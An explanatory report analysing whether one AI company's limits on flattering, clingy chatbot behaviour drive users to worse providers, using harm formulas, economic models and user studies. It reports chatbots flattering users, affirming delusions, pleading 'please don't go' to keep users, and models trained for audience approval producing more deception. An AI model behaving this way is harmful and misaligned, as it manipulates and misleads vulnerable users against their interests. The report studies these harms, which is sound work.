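# Does one AI company's restraint on engagement push users to worse providers?

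## What engagement-maximizing AI is and what restraint means

Some companies have made their AI chatbots less flattering, less clingy or off limits to children. A common objection is that people who liked the old behaviour will look for it elsewhere, and may find it at a company that takes less care of them.

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This model (the trained system that writes the replies) had a more emotional style than its successors. Small's *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose it daily. But more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, and one woman told the BBC she had cried over the "death" of Barry, her AI husband. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* (2026) describes users advising one another on how to move a companion to a different model, most often Claude, made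 by OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

Whether OpenAI's decision reduced total harm depends on how many of these people switched to another chatbot, and on whether that chatbot was better or worse for them than GPT-4o.

### The behaviour and where it comes from

Engagement-maximizing behaviour is chatbot behaviour that a company chooses because it makes people use the product longer or more often, whether or not that serves them. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested five popular apps and told each chatbot that they were about to unsubscribe and delete it. The reply from one app, Nomi, included "please don't go". Three of the five also give users in-app currency for their first visit of the day.

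The purpose of a sentence in a chat is harder to identify than the purpose of a daily reward. In autumn 2026, people on TikTok started telling ChatGPT, as a joke, that they were about to delete it. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) reported that ChatGPT replied with farewells that mentioned remembered dates, events and shared habits. An outsider can't tell from these replies whether anyone at OpenAI meant them to keep people from leaving or whether they were an unintended result of training.

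Sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them beyond what the facts or their interests support. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) gives the example of a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Sycophancy often serves engagement, but a flattering answer to a one-off question may bring no further use. Products can also seek engagement without flattery, for example by offering daily rewards.

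A companion app is a chatbot built around a lasting relationship with a character rather than around tasks. Replika gives each user a single customisable companion, shown as an animated figure in its own room, with a "diary" of what it supposedly did while the user was away. But *Digital Companionship* (2025), a survey of 202 heavy chatbot users with 30 interviews, found that people moved freely between companionship and practical help, however the product was marketed.

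A chatbot can learn to flatter without its developers telling it to. After a model has learned to write from a large body of text, developers train it further on human judgments. People rate or compare replies, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the chatbot to produce replies with high predicted ratings. Flattery often raises the predicted rating, so training reinforces it. Georgetown's brief cites a 2023 study by Anthropic in which models of human preference often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over accurate ones that contradicted the user. Ratings from ordinary users can make this worse, because people usually give a thumbs-up before they know whether the advice was good. OpenAI partly blamed such ratings for the sycophantic update it withdrew in April 2025.

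Product targets can have the same effect. Suppose a team tests two versions of a chatbot on live users and keeps whichever brings more of them back the next day. If the clingier version wins, the company ships it, even though nobody set out to make the chatbot clingy.

### The alleged harms

Critics allege that these products cause dependence, reinforce delusions, expose minors to sexual content and cost people sleep. The evidence is uneven.

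*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries by people describing addictive use. They reported conflict with the rest of their lives and relapses after trying to quit, much as people with other behavioural addictions do. Some users clearly experience their use as out of control, but the study can't show how many, because the researchers looked specifically for posts about addiction. They also acknowledge critics who see too little evidence of real impairment to call this addiction. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), 15% of chatbot users said that chatbots hurt their relationships with other people, 13% said they helped and 72% said neither, though people who depend on chatbots may not judge this effect well.

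Attachment is easier to document. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study in which some users grieved when an update changed a companion's personality. Their grief is evidence of how strong the bond can get, but it is also a harm that restraint itself causes.

The evidence on delusions consists mostly of individual cases, which don't show how common the problem is. In one case that Georgetown's brief takes from the *New York Times*, ChatGPT told a man who suspected he was living in a false reality to give up his sleeping pills and take more ketamine. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) describes eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. Replies like these are well documented, but it is still an allegation that they caused the harm.

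Rauh and colleagues found that one app, Linky, showed sexualised characters to a new account before the user had stated a gender preference, and did not filter explicit messages. They also cite a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once. Explicit material is therefore easy to reach and minors are among the users, but these findings don't show how many minors see it. The evidence on sleep is the weakest, because Shen and colleagues mention sleep problems as a harm of technology addictions in general, and applying this to AI relies on an analogy with products such as online games.

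### Providers and their users

General assistants have by far the most users. ChatGPT's app reached one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT and 24% used Gemini, Google's assistant, in a February 2026 survey. Only 3% used Character.AI, a large companion app where people chat with characters made by other users, but the figure was 7% among those under 30. When Ipsos (2026) asked in March about use in the past week, the shares were 31% for ChatGPT and 1% for Character.AI.

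There are many small companion apps besides the large ones. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025, and note that apps in this market appear and shut down frequently. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, and the developer can't then make that copy less flattering.

British figures for companion apps look much higher. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 20.2% had tried one. That figure is best read as an upper bound, because almost a third of those people had done so only once or twice, and the volunteers on the online panel use AI more than most people. Of the panel, 92.7% had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% in another 2026 survey that Enock and Margetts cite.

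Much AI companionship takes place on general assistants. In Pew's survey, 4% of American adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, so both groups are larger than Character.AI's adult user base. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, found that 36.7% of cases involved ChatGPT, 2.6% Character.AI, 1.6% Replika and 1.3% local or open-source models. Character.AI's devoted users may well gather in other forums, but a change to ChatGPT's manner probably still affects more human-AI relationships than the same change to any companion app would.

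### How many people already use a rival

Switching is easier for someone who already has an account elsewhere. Estimates of the share of users who multihome, meaning they use several competing providers at the same time, range from 14% to 82%, mostly because researchers count different things.

The low figure comes from Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), which tracked app use in the United States in the second quarter of 2026 and counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. By that standard, 86% of users had one chatbot, 11% had two and 3% had three or more. The high figure comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), which asked 170 respondents which assistants they had actively used in the past six months. It found that 82.4% named at least two. The survey recruited largely through technology forums on Reddit, so it represents enthusiasts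 much better than other users.

Weekly surveys fall in between. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* reports a May 2026 poll in which 43% of adults had used ChatGPT in the past week and 38% had used Gemini. If 65% used any AI, at least 16% of adults must have used both, or about a quarter of that week's AI users. Overlap also seems to be growing. *State of Consumer AI 2025*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, reports that for most of 2025 fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another big provider. By March 2026, the firm's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) put the share of weekly ChatGPT web users who also used Gemini at roughly 20%.

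Users who try a rival chatbot don't necessarily leave the old one. Apptopia compared the 30 days before and after users of one chatbot downloaded another, for four pairs of apps. In three pairs, users spent more time in the old app after the download. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, whose time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5%. However, these users all chose to try something new, and were not reacting to the loss of a feature they loved.

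### Forms of restraint

Unilateral restraint is a limit that one company puts on its own product but its rivals don't have to follow. A market-wide restriction covers all or nearly all providers, usually by law. Both can take several forms, and different forms affect different people.

Changing the default tone affects most users because few people change the settings. In Enock and Margetts's survey, 74.8% of regular users had left the tone as it was. Users can also easily undo the change if the company lets them pick another personality. Retiring a model affects the few who had chosen it, and they can't switch back. Even a small share of users can be many people, since Moore puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million, and 0.1% of that is 900,000.

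A time limit leaves the chatbot as appealing as before and affects only the heaviest users, who also have the most reason to open a second app when they reach it. Excluding minors, as Character.AI has done with its open-ended chats, works only as well as the company can identify them. A company can also refuse only one kind of content, such as sexual role-play, but users notice. Content filtering was among the most common frustrations that Awan and colleagues recorded, and people chose Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for its content policy.

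### Worse providers, and what users can do

A worse provider may check ages less strictly, for example by accepting whatever birth date a user types. It may lack crisis safeguards, such as pointing someone who mentions suicide to a helpline. It may protect privacy poorly. Linky, for example, suggested that the user turn off their VPN, software that hides a person's location and traffic. Its design may also be more manipulative. In the five apps they studied, Rauh and colleagues counted 87 cases of misleading or withheld information and 100 of skewed choices, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X".

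These faults don't always go together. An open-weight model on a home computer doesn't send the conversation to any company, which is excellent for privacy, but it has no age check and no crisis safeguard beyond what the model learned in training. A GPT-4o user who moves to Claude has changed providers, but not obviously to a worse one.

Someone who dislikes a new limit can do four things:

- **Stay** and accept the change.
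- **Circumvent** it, which means continuing to use the restricted product by evading the limit, for example with a false age or a VPN. GPT-4o's users had an unusually open route. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the model would remain available through the API, the interface that lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software.
- **Switch** to another provider. Displacement is the movement of use, and of the harm that goes with it, from a restricted product to another one.
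- **Stop** using such products and do something else. Economists call that something else the outside option. It could be a friend, a novel, a video game or an earlier night.

Many people will do more than one of these. A person with two chatbots on their phone can move an hour a day from one to the other without closing either account, and a count of each company's users would not show the change.

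## How to work out whether restraint lowers total harm

Counting hours instead of accounts gets around this problem. Take an average hour that people spent with a chatbot before its maker, company A, restrained it. The harm per former hour is the harm at each place where that time may go afterwards, weighted by the share of hours that end up there:

harm afterwards = s·hA′ + c·hA + (1 − s − c)·[d·hB + (1 − d)·h0]

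The share of hours that stay under the new rules is s, and the share in which users get around them is c. The diversion ratio d is the share of departing hours that goes to rivals. The harm done by an hour is hA with the old product, hA′ with the reformed product, hB with the rival and h0 with the outside option. Restraint lowers total harm if the sum is less than hA.

Harm here means net harm, after subtracting any good the hour does. So h0 can be negative if the person calls a friend instead. It can also be higher than hA if someone having a bad night had only the chatbot to talk to.

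### The break-even point

The hardest of these numbers to find out is usually hB, so it helps to know how bad the rival would have to be to cancel the benefit. Set the harm afterwards equal to hA, and write L for 1 − s − c, the share of hours that leave. Since s, c and L add up to 1, the old harm hA splits into matching pieces: s·hA + c·hA + L·d·hA + L·(1 − d)·hA. The circumventing hours appear on both sides and drop out, which leaves

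L·d·(hB − hA) = s·(hA − hA′) + L·(1 − d)·(hA − h0)

The left side is the extra harm from hours that go to a worse rival. The right side is the gain from hours that stay plus the gain from hours that leave the market. Dividing by L·d gives the break-even value:

hB = hA + [s·(hA − hA′) + L·(1 − d)·(hA − h0)] / (L·d)

If the rival is exactly as harmful as A was before the change, restraint can't raise total harm, as long as A's reformed product and the outside option are no worse than A's old product. Evading the limit reduces the benefit but can't turn it into a loss, unless it also makes the product more dangerous. That could happen to a teenager who gives a false age and so loses the protections meant for teenagers.

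The terms that matter depend on the form of restraint. When a company changes its default tone, s is probably close to 1 and most of the effect comes from hA − hA′. When it excludes minors, s is zero for them, and restraint helps only if d·hB + (1 − d)·h0 is less than hA. For example, if the outside option does no harm and the rival is twice as harmful as A, excluding minors helps when fewer than half of the hours they spent with A go to the rival. The same test applies to the hours that a time limit cuts off.

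For chatbots, d is mostly guesswork. Adult sites are one of the few markets where researchers have measured something close to it.

The formula also omits the one-off grief of losing a companion. If the rival's product is so absorbing that one hour with A becomes two hours with the rival, hB has to include the harm from both hours.

### One restraint, two results

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot and each suffers one unit of harm. The company adds a limit that cuts harm by 60% for everyone who stays. Four people leave for a rival that is twice as harmful as the original chatbot, and nobody gets around the limit or stops using chatbots. The 96 who stay now suffer 38.4 units between them and the four who leave suffer 8, so the total falls from 100 to 46.4.

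Now suppose that five heavy users suffer half of the harm, 10 units each, and that the four users who leave are all from this group. The reform, the rival and the number of departures are the same as before, but total harm rises to 104 units.

| | Everyone suffers equally | Five users carry half the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Old harm of those who stay | 96 | 60 |
| Their harm after the 60% cut | 38.4 | 24 |
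| Old harm of the four who leave | 4 | 40 |
| Their harm at the rival | 8 | 80 |
| Total afterwards | 46.4 | 104 |
| Break-even harm of the rival, relative to A | 15.4 times | 1.9 times |

The break-even value is the original total harm minus the harm that remains among users who stay, divided by the leavers' harm before the reform. If harm is equal across users, this is (100 − 38.4)/4, or 15.4, so the restraint would still lower total harm if a rival were fifteen times as harmful as A was before the reform. If the leavers are heavy users, it is (100 − 24)/40, or 1.9, so a rival twice as harmful would raise total harm.

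The average misleads because it treats the users who leave as typical. The four users out of 100 who left accounted for 40% of the harm, but a company that tracked only its user numbers would see very little displacement and probably call the reform a success. Counting hours instead of people corrects only part of this error. It captures heavy users' extra hours, but an hour may also do more harm to someone who is isolated or unwell. The safe method is to apply the formula to each group separately and add up the results.

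Some evidence suggests that the people at risk are a small group of heavy users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combined an analysis of real conversations with a 28-day randomised trial. Most users in the sample had fairly neutral or task-oriented conversations, while a small group of heavy users often had emotional ones. In both parts of the study, very heavy use, such as the top tenth, was associated with signs of emotional dependence and less perceived socialising. This doesn't establish that heavy use caused the dependence, since people who were lonely at the start also fared worse. The study also doesn't measure heavy users' share of the total harm, so the "half" in the example is an assumption.

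The claim that heavy users leave is also an assumption. They have the most reason to leave, because the restraint takes away what they came for. But someone attached to a particular character may find that no rival offers it, and may stay or quit altogether.

Even in the bad case, restraint would lower total harm if a modest number of the people who leave stopped rather than switched to the rival. If what they do instead is harmless, total harm returns to 100 when 95% of the leavers' use goes to the rival, and it is lower for any smaller share. At 50%, it is 64. So the pessimistic result holds only if a few people account for much of the harm, those same people leave at a high rate, and almost none of them simply stop.

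### What rivals may do

The calculation so far assumes that the rival doesn't respond. In the heavy-user example, if the rival copies the restraint and likewise cuts its harm by 60%, hB falls from 2 to 0.8 and the total falls from 104 to 56. If it instead makes its product clingier to attract the leavers and hB rises to 3, the total rises to 144, and the rival's existing users, who aren't in the formula, are worse off too. New companies may also enter the market to serve people who would otherwise have stopped, which raises d. If d had been 50%, entry that raised it to 100% would increase the total from 64 to 104.

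Economists have modelled these incentives for other attention businesses. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models a consumer who first decides which platforms to join and then divides her time among them. Each platform earns more the longer she stays, and each chooses how addictive to be. The model defines a more addictive platform as one that is less worth joining but makes each further minute more tempting once she has joined.

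In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competition has two opposite effects on how addictive platforms are. A consumer with alternatives can refuse to join a bad platform, which discourages addictiveness. But platforms also compete for her time, and the more addictive one gets more of it. They prove that the second effect outweighs the first when her time is scarce enough, because addictive features then can't increase her total use and only move it from one platform to another.

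With the functions used for the paper's plots, a consumer who spends a units of time on a platform with addictiveness d gets a benefit of 1 − e^−(a − d) and loses 0.5 per unit of time. If she has only 0.6 units to spend, a monopolist sets d at zero, since she will spend all her time there anyway. Two competitors each set it at about 0.07, which leaves her about a quarter worse off than under the monopolist. If she has 1.2 units, the monopolist sets the higher d, at about 0.31, the most she will put up with, while the competitors each set it at about 0.21.

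The same functions can be used to test unilateral restraint. If the consumer again has 0.6 units and one of the two platforms is held at zero addictiveness, the other raises its addictiveness from about 0.07 to 0.09 and takes 57% of her time instead of half. Critics are therefore right that restraint makes the rival worse and sends it more use. But the consumer still gains overall, and ends up as well off as under the harmless monopolist. She can always drop the rival and use only the restrained platform, so the rival can't leave her worse off than that.

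This depends on the user knowing before she joins what the product will do to her, and being able to stay away. Ichihashi and Kim write that their model suits people who are susceptible to addictive features but recognise it. If someone doesn't foresee the pull of a companion app, nothing limits the rival to 0.09. The model also has just one consumer, so it can't represent a case where most people benefit and a few are much worse off, which is what reversed the result of the worked example.

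They also find that when addictive features cost enough to build, every platform earns more if all accept a common cap on these features, because the platforms' features mostly offset one another. They find, too, that platforms choose zero addictiveness if they charge a flat fee and earn nothing from extra minutes. But the consumer isn't always better off under the flat fee, since paying it can harm her more than the addictiveness did.

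### Will rivals copy the restraint?

A numerical example in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) is more hopeful. When Instagram's competitors become more addictive, Instagram's most profitable policy becomes more addictive too. This implies that if competitors became less addictive, Instagram's most profitable policy would as well. However, the example treats the competitors as one large group, and one company's restraint would barely change how addictive that group is overall.

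Competition can also restrain a company directly. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models a provider that decides, query by query, whether to put advertising in an AI-generated answer. As the alternatives improve, the provider shows ads to fewer users, because users annoyed by ads can switch to a competitor.

This works because users dislike the ads. It would work for sycophancy only if users disliked flattery, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that participants did not prefer more sycophancy, while *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) argues that sycophancy encourages adoption and so gives developers little reason to curb it.

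If competition strongly rewarded flattery, newer models should flatter more than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and counted how many of the considerations in each reply supported the user's initial leaning. They found that leading models are not becoming more sycophantic over time. This is some evidence that competition is not pushing companies toward more flattery, but it covers only first replies to questions about decisions. The trend could easily be different for how companion apps behave in the third month of a relationship.

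Telling customers what rivals do can fail to win a restrained company any business. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. In their example, a Hilton room costs the hotel $100 to provide. Hilton advertises it at $80 and makes up the difference from guests who don't think ahead and spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service. A competitor called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras for free, and warns everyone about Hilton. But a guest who hears the warning can book at Hilton and avoid the extras, for instance by bringing a mobile phone. Even counting the inconvenience as $10, the stay costs the guest only $90, so the guest stays with Hilton and Transparent gains no business from its warning.

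Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". In their model, hidden charges survive even with free advertising and intense competition if enough customers don't think ahead. The share of such customers must exceed the cost of avoiding the extras divided by the price of the extras, which in the hotel example is 10/20, or half. Gabaix and Laibson expect customers to learn over time, but also expect new customers to arrive and firms to invent new hidden charges.

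Suppose a chatbot is cheap because heavy users bring in most of the money. A user who learns about its tricks can keep using it, switch off the notifications and ignore the compliments. Telling people about the tricks may then protect them without rewarding the company that told them, because they stay with its rival. They are like hotel guests who avoid phone charges by bringing their own phone, but the analogy breaks down for people who can't easily avoid the harmful part, such as someone already dependent on an AI companion.

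### Models of competing AI providers

The most optimistic recent model of AI companies is in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, by Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025). In it, a user consults AI systems whose makers all have aims that differ from hers. The central condition is that some weighted average of those aims comes close to her own. For example, a doctor might use several medical AIs that each favour their own maker's drugs, and these biases cancel because they point in different directions. Collina and colleagues prove that if the user tries the systems and then picks the one that serves her best, competition gives her almost what a perfectly aligned system would.

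Engagement does not fit this condition well. If every company trains its chatbot on ratings that reward flattery, all the chatbots err in the same direction and no average of them removes the error. The proof also assumes that users choose the system that is best for them, but someone who leaves a restrained chatbot because it has stopped flattering them is choosing by a different standard.

A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends the model to many users with different aims. The guarantee still holds if each provider can tailor its system to each user. If every provider must offer one system to everybody, competition can leave all users with nothing useful, because a provider may withhold help from everyone to avoid an outcome it dislikes for some. Tailoring could also make restraint easier, since a company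 that changes its chatbot's behaviour only for people who show signs of dependence gives the other 95 users no reason to leave. But the departure of the remaining five matters most, so tailoring alone doesn't solve the heavy-user problem.

*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) helps to answer whether a rival can survive on the users who leave a more restrained company. In the paper's model of the market, platforms choose which AI model to offer and users go to the platform they like best. One example has two equally large groups of users. The first AI model scores 0.90 with one group and 0.35 with the other, while the second scores 0.85 and 0.80. The second is far better on average, but a platform still offers the first because it attracts the whole of one group. A clingy companion could survive in the same way, scoring poorly with the general public but keeping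 devoted users who find nothing else as good.

It is harder for a platform to survive by serving a small group. According to Wei and colleagues, it is a stable outcome for all platforms to offer the same model if the largest group makes up at least 1 − 1/(1 + 2Γ/ρ) of users. Here ρ is the smallest advantage that this model has with the largest group, and Γ is the biggest difference between models in any other group. If the minority's preferences are ten times as strong as the majority's, the threshold is about 95%, so the guarantee stops holding when the minority exceeds about 5% of users.

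More choice does not always help users in this theoretical model. In another example, a third AI model with broad appeal enters and both platforms switch to it. Average user welfare falls from 0.85 to 0.84 because one group loses the AI model that suited it. But welfare here means how much users like what they get, so a group could be better off losing an option it likes if that option harms it.

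### The "Moloch's Bargain" experiment

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to language models when developers train them to win an audience. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different biographies, who commented on the messages and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model that wrote the messages on the one that the majority preferred. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

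After training, the models competed against their original versions on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. The most striking result was for social media posts, where Qwen, trained on comments, won 57.5% of comparisons and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, a 188.6% increase. Llama also beat its original version on this task, winning 52.4% of comparisons, but its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

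This was the exception among El and Zou's ten combinations of two models and five measures of harm. Harmful content increased in the other nine, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small. When Llama trained on comments in the sales task, it won 55.9% of comparisons and its rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14.0%. The paper's abstract reports this increase alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, which comes from a different training run.

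El and Zou got weaker results with a second simulated audience, which they described by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18.0% on average, and populist rhetoric in elections by 19.3%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%.

El and Zou also showed the sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. So the gain in persuasiveness carried over to humans, at least for product descriptions. The test doesn't show that people would accept being misled. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

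A simulated audience also can't stand in for a market of chatbot users. It chose between two messages each time, and couldn't later discover that a product claim was false, cancel a subscription, or stop using the chatbot for the night. The experiment therefore gives no values for s, d or h0. The competitors were versions of the same model, so the experiment also didn't show a careful company losing users to a careless one. El and Zou do show that training for approval can increase deception even when developers don't ask for it. This makes it plausible that a rival's hB would rise if it trained its chatbot to win over users who leave the restrained company, but gives little indication of how much.

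### "If we don't, someone worse will"

A company that prefers not to restrain itself can easily argue that users are better off with it. People want this kind of chatbot, the argument goes, and if the company stops offering it, they will get it from someone with weaker safeguards.

In the formula, this means that harm afterwards would exceed hA. The simplest version assumes that nobody stays, circumvents or stops, so s and c are zero, d is 1, and the sum reduces to hB. Under those assumptions, restraint is a mistake if the rival is even slightly worse.

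But these are extreme assumptions. If some people accept the reformed product or give up the habit, restraint raises total harm only when the rival is worse by more than the margin given by the break-even value. A company that makes this argument honestly should be able to estimate how many users would leave, how much of the harm falls on them, where they would go and how much worse it is there. In the example with five heavy users, the argument was right when the rival was twice as harmful and wrong when it was 1.8 times as harmful, so "someone worse" is too vague to settle the matter.

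"Someone else will do it anyway" is a weaker claim than "users will go to a worse provider", though people often treat the two as the same. If the other provider is only as harmful as A, the total in the heavy-user example is 64 instead of 100, because the company's restraint still helps everyone except the four people who left.

A company may also argue that if it loses users, it will lose the money and influence it needs to improve the industry. The formula doesn't cover this future harm, and the strength of the argument depends partly on how the company earns its money. If four of 100 users on a flat subscription leave, the company loses 4% of its revenue, however heavily those four used the product. A company that earns its money from advertising could lose far more if the four were heavy users, because its revenue depends on the time people spend. So the companies that lose most from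 restraint are often those whose income depends on heavy use, and they have the strongest motive to believe that their rivals are worse.

The main reply to the argument is that every company can make it. If five companies each decline to change because the other four are worse, at least one of them must be wrong, since the most harmful of the five has no worse rival. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which one that is. Each company knows its own safeguards well but knows its rivals' mostly from complaints and headlines, so several can sincerely believe they are the careful one.

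The argument against restraint is also partly self-fulfilling. Rivals stay harmful in part because they reason the same way, each using the others as an excuse not to change. If the rival in the heavy-user example had accepted the same 60% cut, total harm would have been 56, and fewer people would have had a reason to leave.

This reply doesn't prove that a company should act alone. If the harm from users moving to worse providers would outweigh the benefit of restraint, acting alone increases total harm, even though the company itself behaves well. But a company in that position has good reason to want a limit that also binds its rivals. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a common cap would even raise its profits if addictive features are costly enough to build. If a company says a worse provider would step in, but lobbies against any rule that would stop that provider, there is reason to doubt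 its sincerity.

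## Experiments on whether users prefer flattery and keep coming back for it

When a company makes its chatbot less flattering, users will switch to a worse provider only if they want the flattery enough to leave for it. To count these users directly, researchers would have to remove the flattery from a chatbot people already use and record where they go. They have mostly run easier tests of whether people rate a flattering chatbot higher, enjoy it more, pick it over another, or say they would use it again. Their results look contradictory, largely because each team compared the flattering chatbot with a different alternative.

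### Economic decisions: no demand for extra flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann came close to observing a market choice. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. Most were standard problems from experimental economics, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or how to divide money between a savings account and a fund. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In about a third of the tasks they then decided on their own. In the rest they decided after talking for up to four minutes with a chatbot, either a baseline version meant to behave like ChatGPT or a more sycophantic one. The sycophantic version had the same instructions as the baseline plus one sentence telling it to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

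Even the baseline chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. But compared with no chat, it moved people away from that leaning, narrowing the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made people's errors smaller in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the gap to widen. The most likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions things people have overlooked.

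With the more sycophantic version, 77% of considerations supported the user, and the gap was about the same as without a chat. So the extra flattery removed most of this effect, but it didn't make people's choices more extreme than if they had decided alone.

After each chat, participants rated its usefulness and their enjoyment on five-point scales. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann acted on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, so a careless answer could have consequences. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower on usefulness and 0.03 points lower on enjoyment. On average, 65% of participants wanted the same chatbot again, and this share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version, an only marginally significant difference. These effects are tiny, so they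 are better evidence that extra flattery did not make the chatbot more appealing than that people disliked it.

The underlying model mattered more. Half of the chats used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, and participants were 5.6 points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again. They didn't know which model they had talked to, whereas the people who petitioned to save GPT-4o did, and many of those petitioners had months of conversations with it. Their loyalty may come more from that history than from anything a new user would notice in a four-minute chat.

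Conlon and Schwardmann found similar evidence when they compared the version with the extra sentence to 54 other models. All 54 raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but none was as sycophantic as that version. Companies could easily add such a sentence. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing products may already be close to the level of validation users like best.

This result is a reason to expect fewer users to leave when a company has made its chatbot more flattering than ordinary products and then returns it to the ordinary level. It also suggests that a rival would gain little by deliberately exceeding that level. But neither chatbot in the experiment was less flattering than ordinary products, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how many users a company would lose by going below the ordinary level.

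### Personal quarrels and politics: a clear preference

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the poster in every case, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that took either the forum's view or GPT-4o's. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

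Participants rated the sycophantic replies roughly 9% to 15% higher for quality. After the live chat, they also rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher if it had been sycophantic. The 13% is a difference in average scores on a seven-point scale, not in the number of people who would return.

The same chats left the sycophantic group 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

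The critical chatbot was a harsh comparison, though. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Companies are unlikely to release a chatbot that condemns its users, so the 13% probably overstates how much appeal a company would lose by flattering less. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. If that is common, a company could drop explicit praise without making many users feel rejected.

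In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written every reply. Participants were more willing to go back to the supposed person, by 0.67 points on the seven-point scale. So people may accept a friend in place of a chatbot, but the friend will probably flatter them less, because the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

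In political conversations too, 3,285 participants across three experiments consistently preferred chatbots that validated their views to chatbots that challenged them (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. It validated some participants' opinions on gun control, questioned others', and had no special instructions for a third group. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. Flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones had the opposite effect.

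Participants also saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone who leaves a restrained chatbot may therefore believe they are escaping bias, and a warning that the rival flatters its users might not persuade them.

The third experiment, in which Rathje and colleagues separated validation from facts, is the most useful for a company considering restraint. Some chatbots only agreed or disagreed, while others also gave information. People's enjoyment came from the validation, but their attitudes became more extreme mainly because of one-sided facts. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of supporting arguments predicted a chatbot's effect on choices better than its flattering language did. A company might therefore keep the kind tone that users enjoy and still remove much of the harm by including opposing arguments. If so, many more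 users would stay than if it also dropped the kind tone.

### A choice between flattering and neutral chatbots

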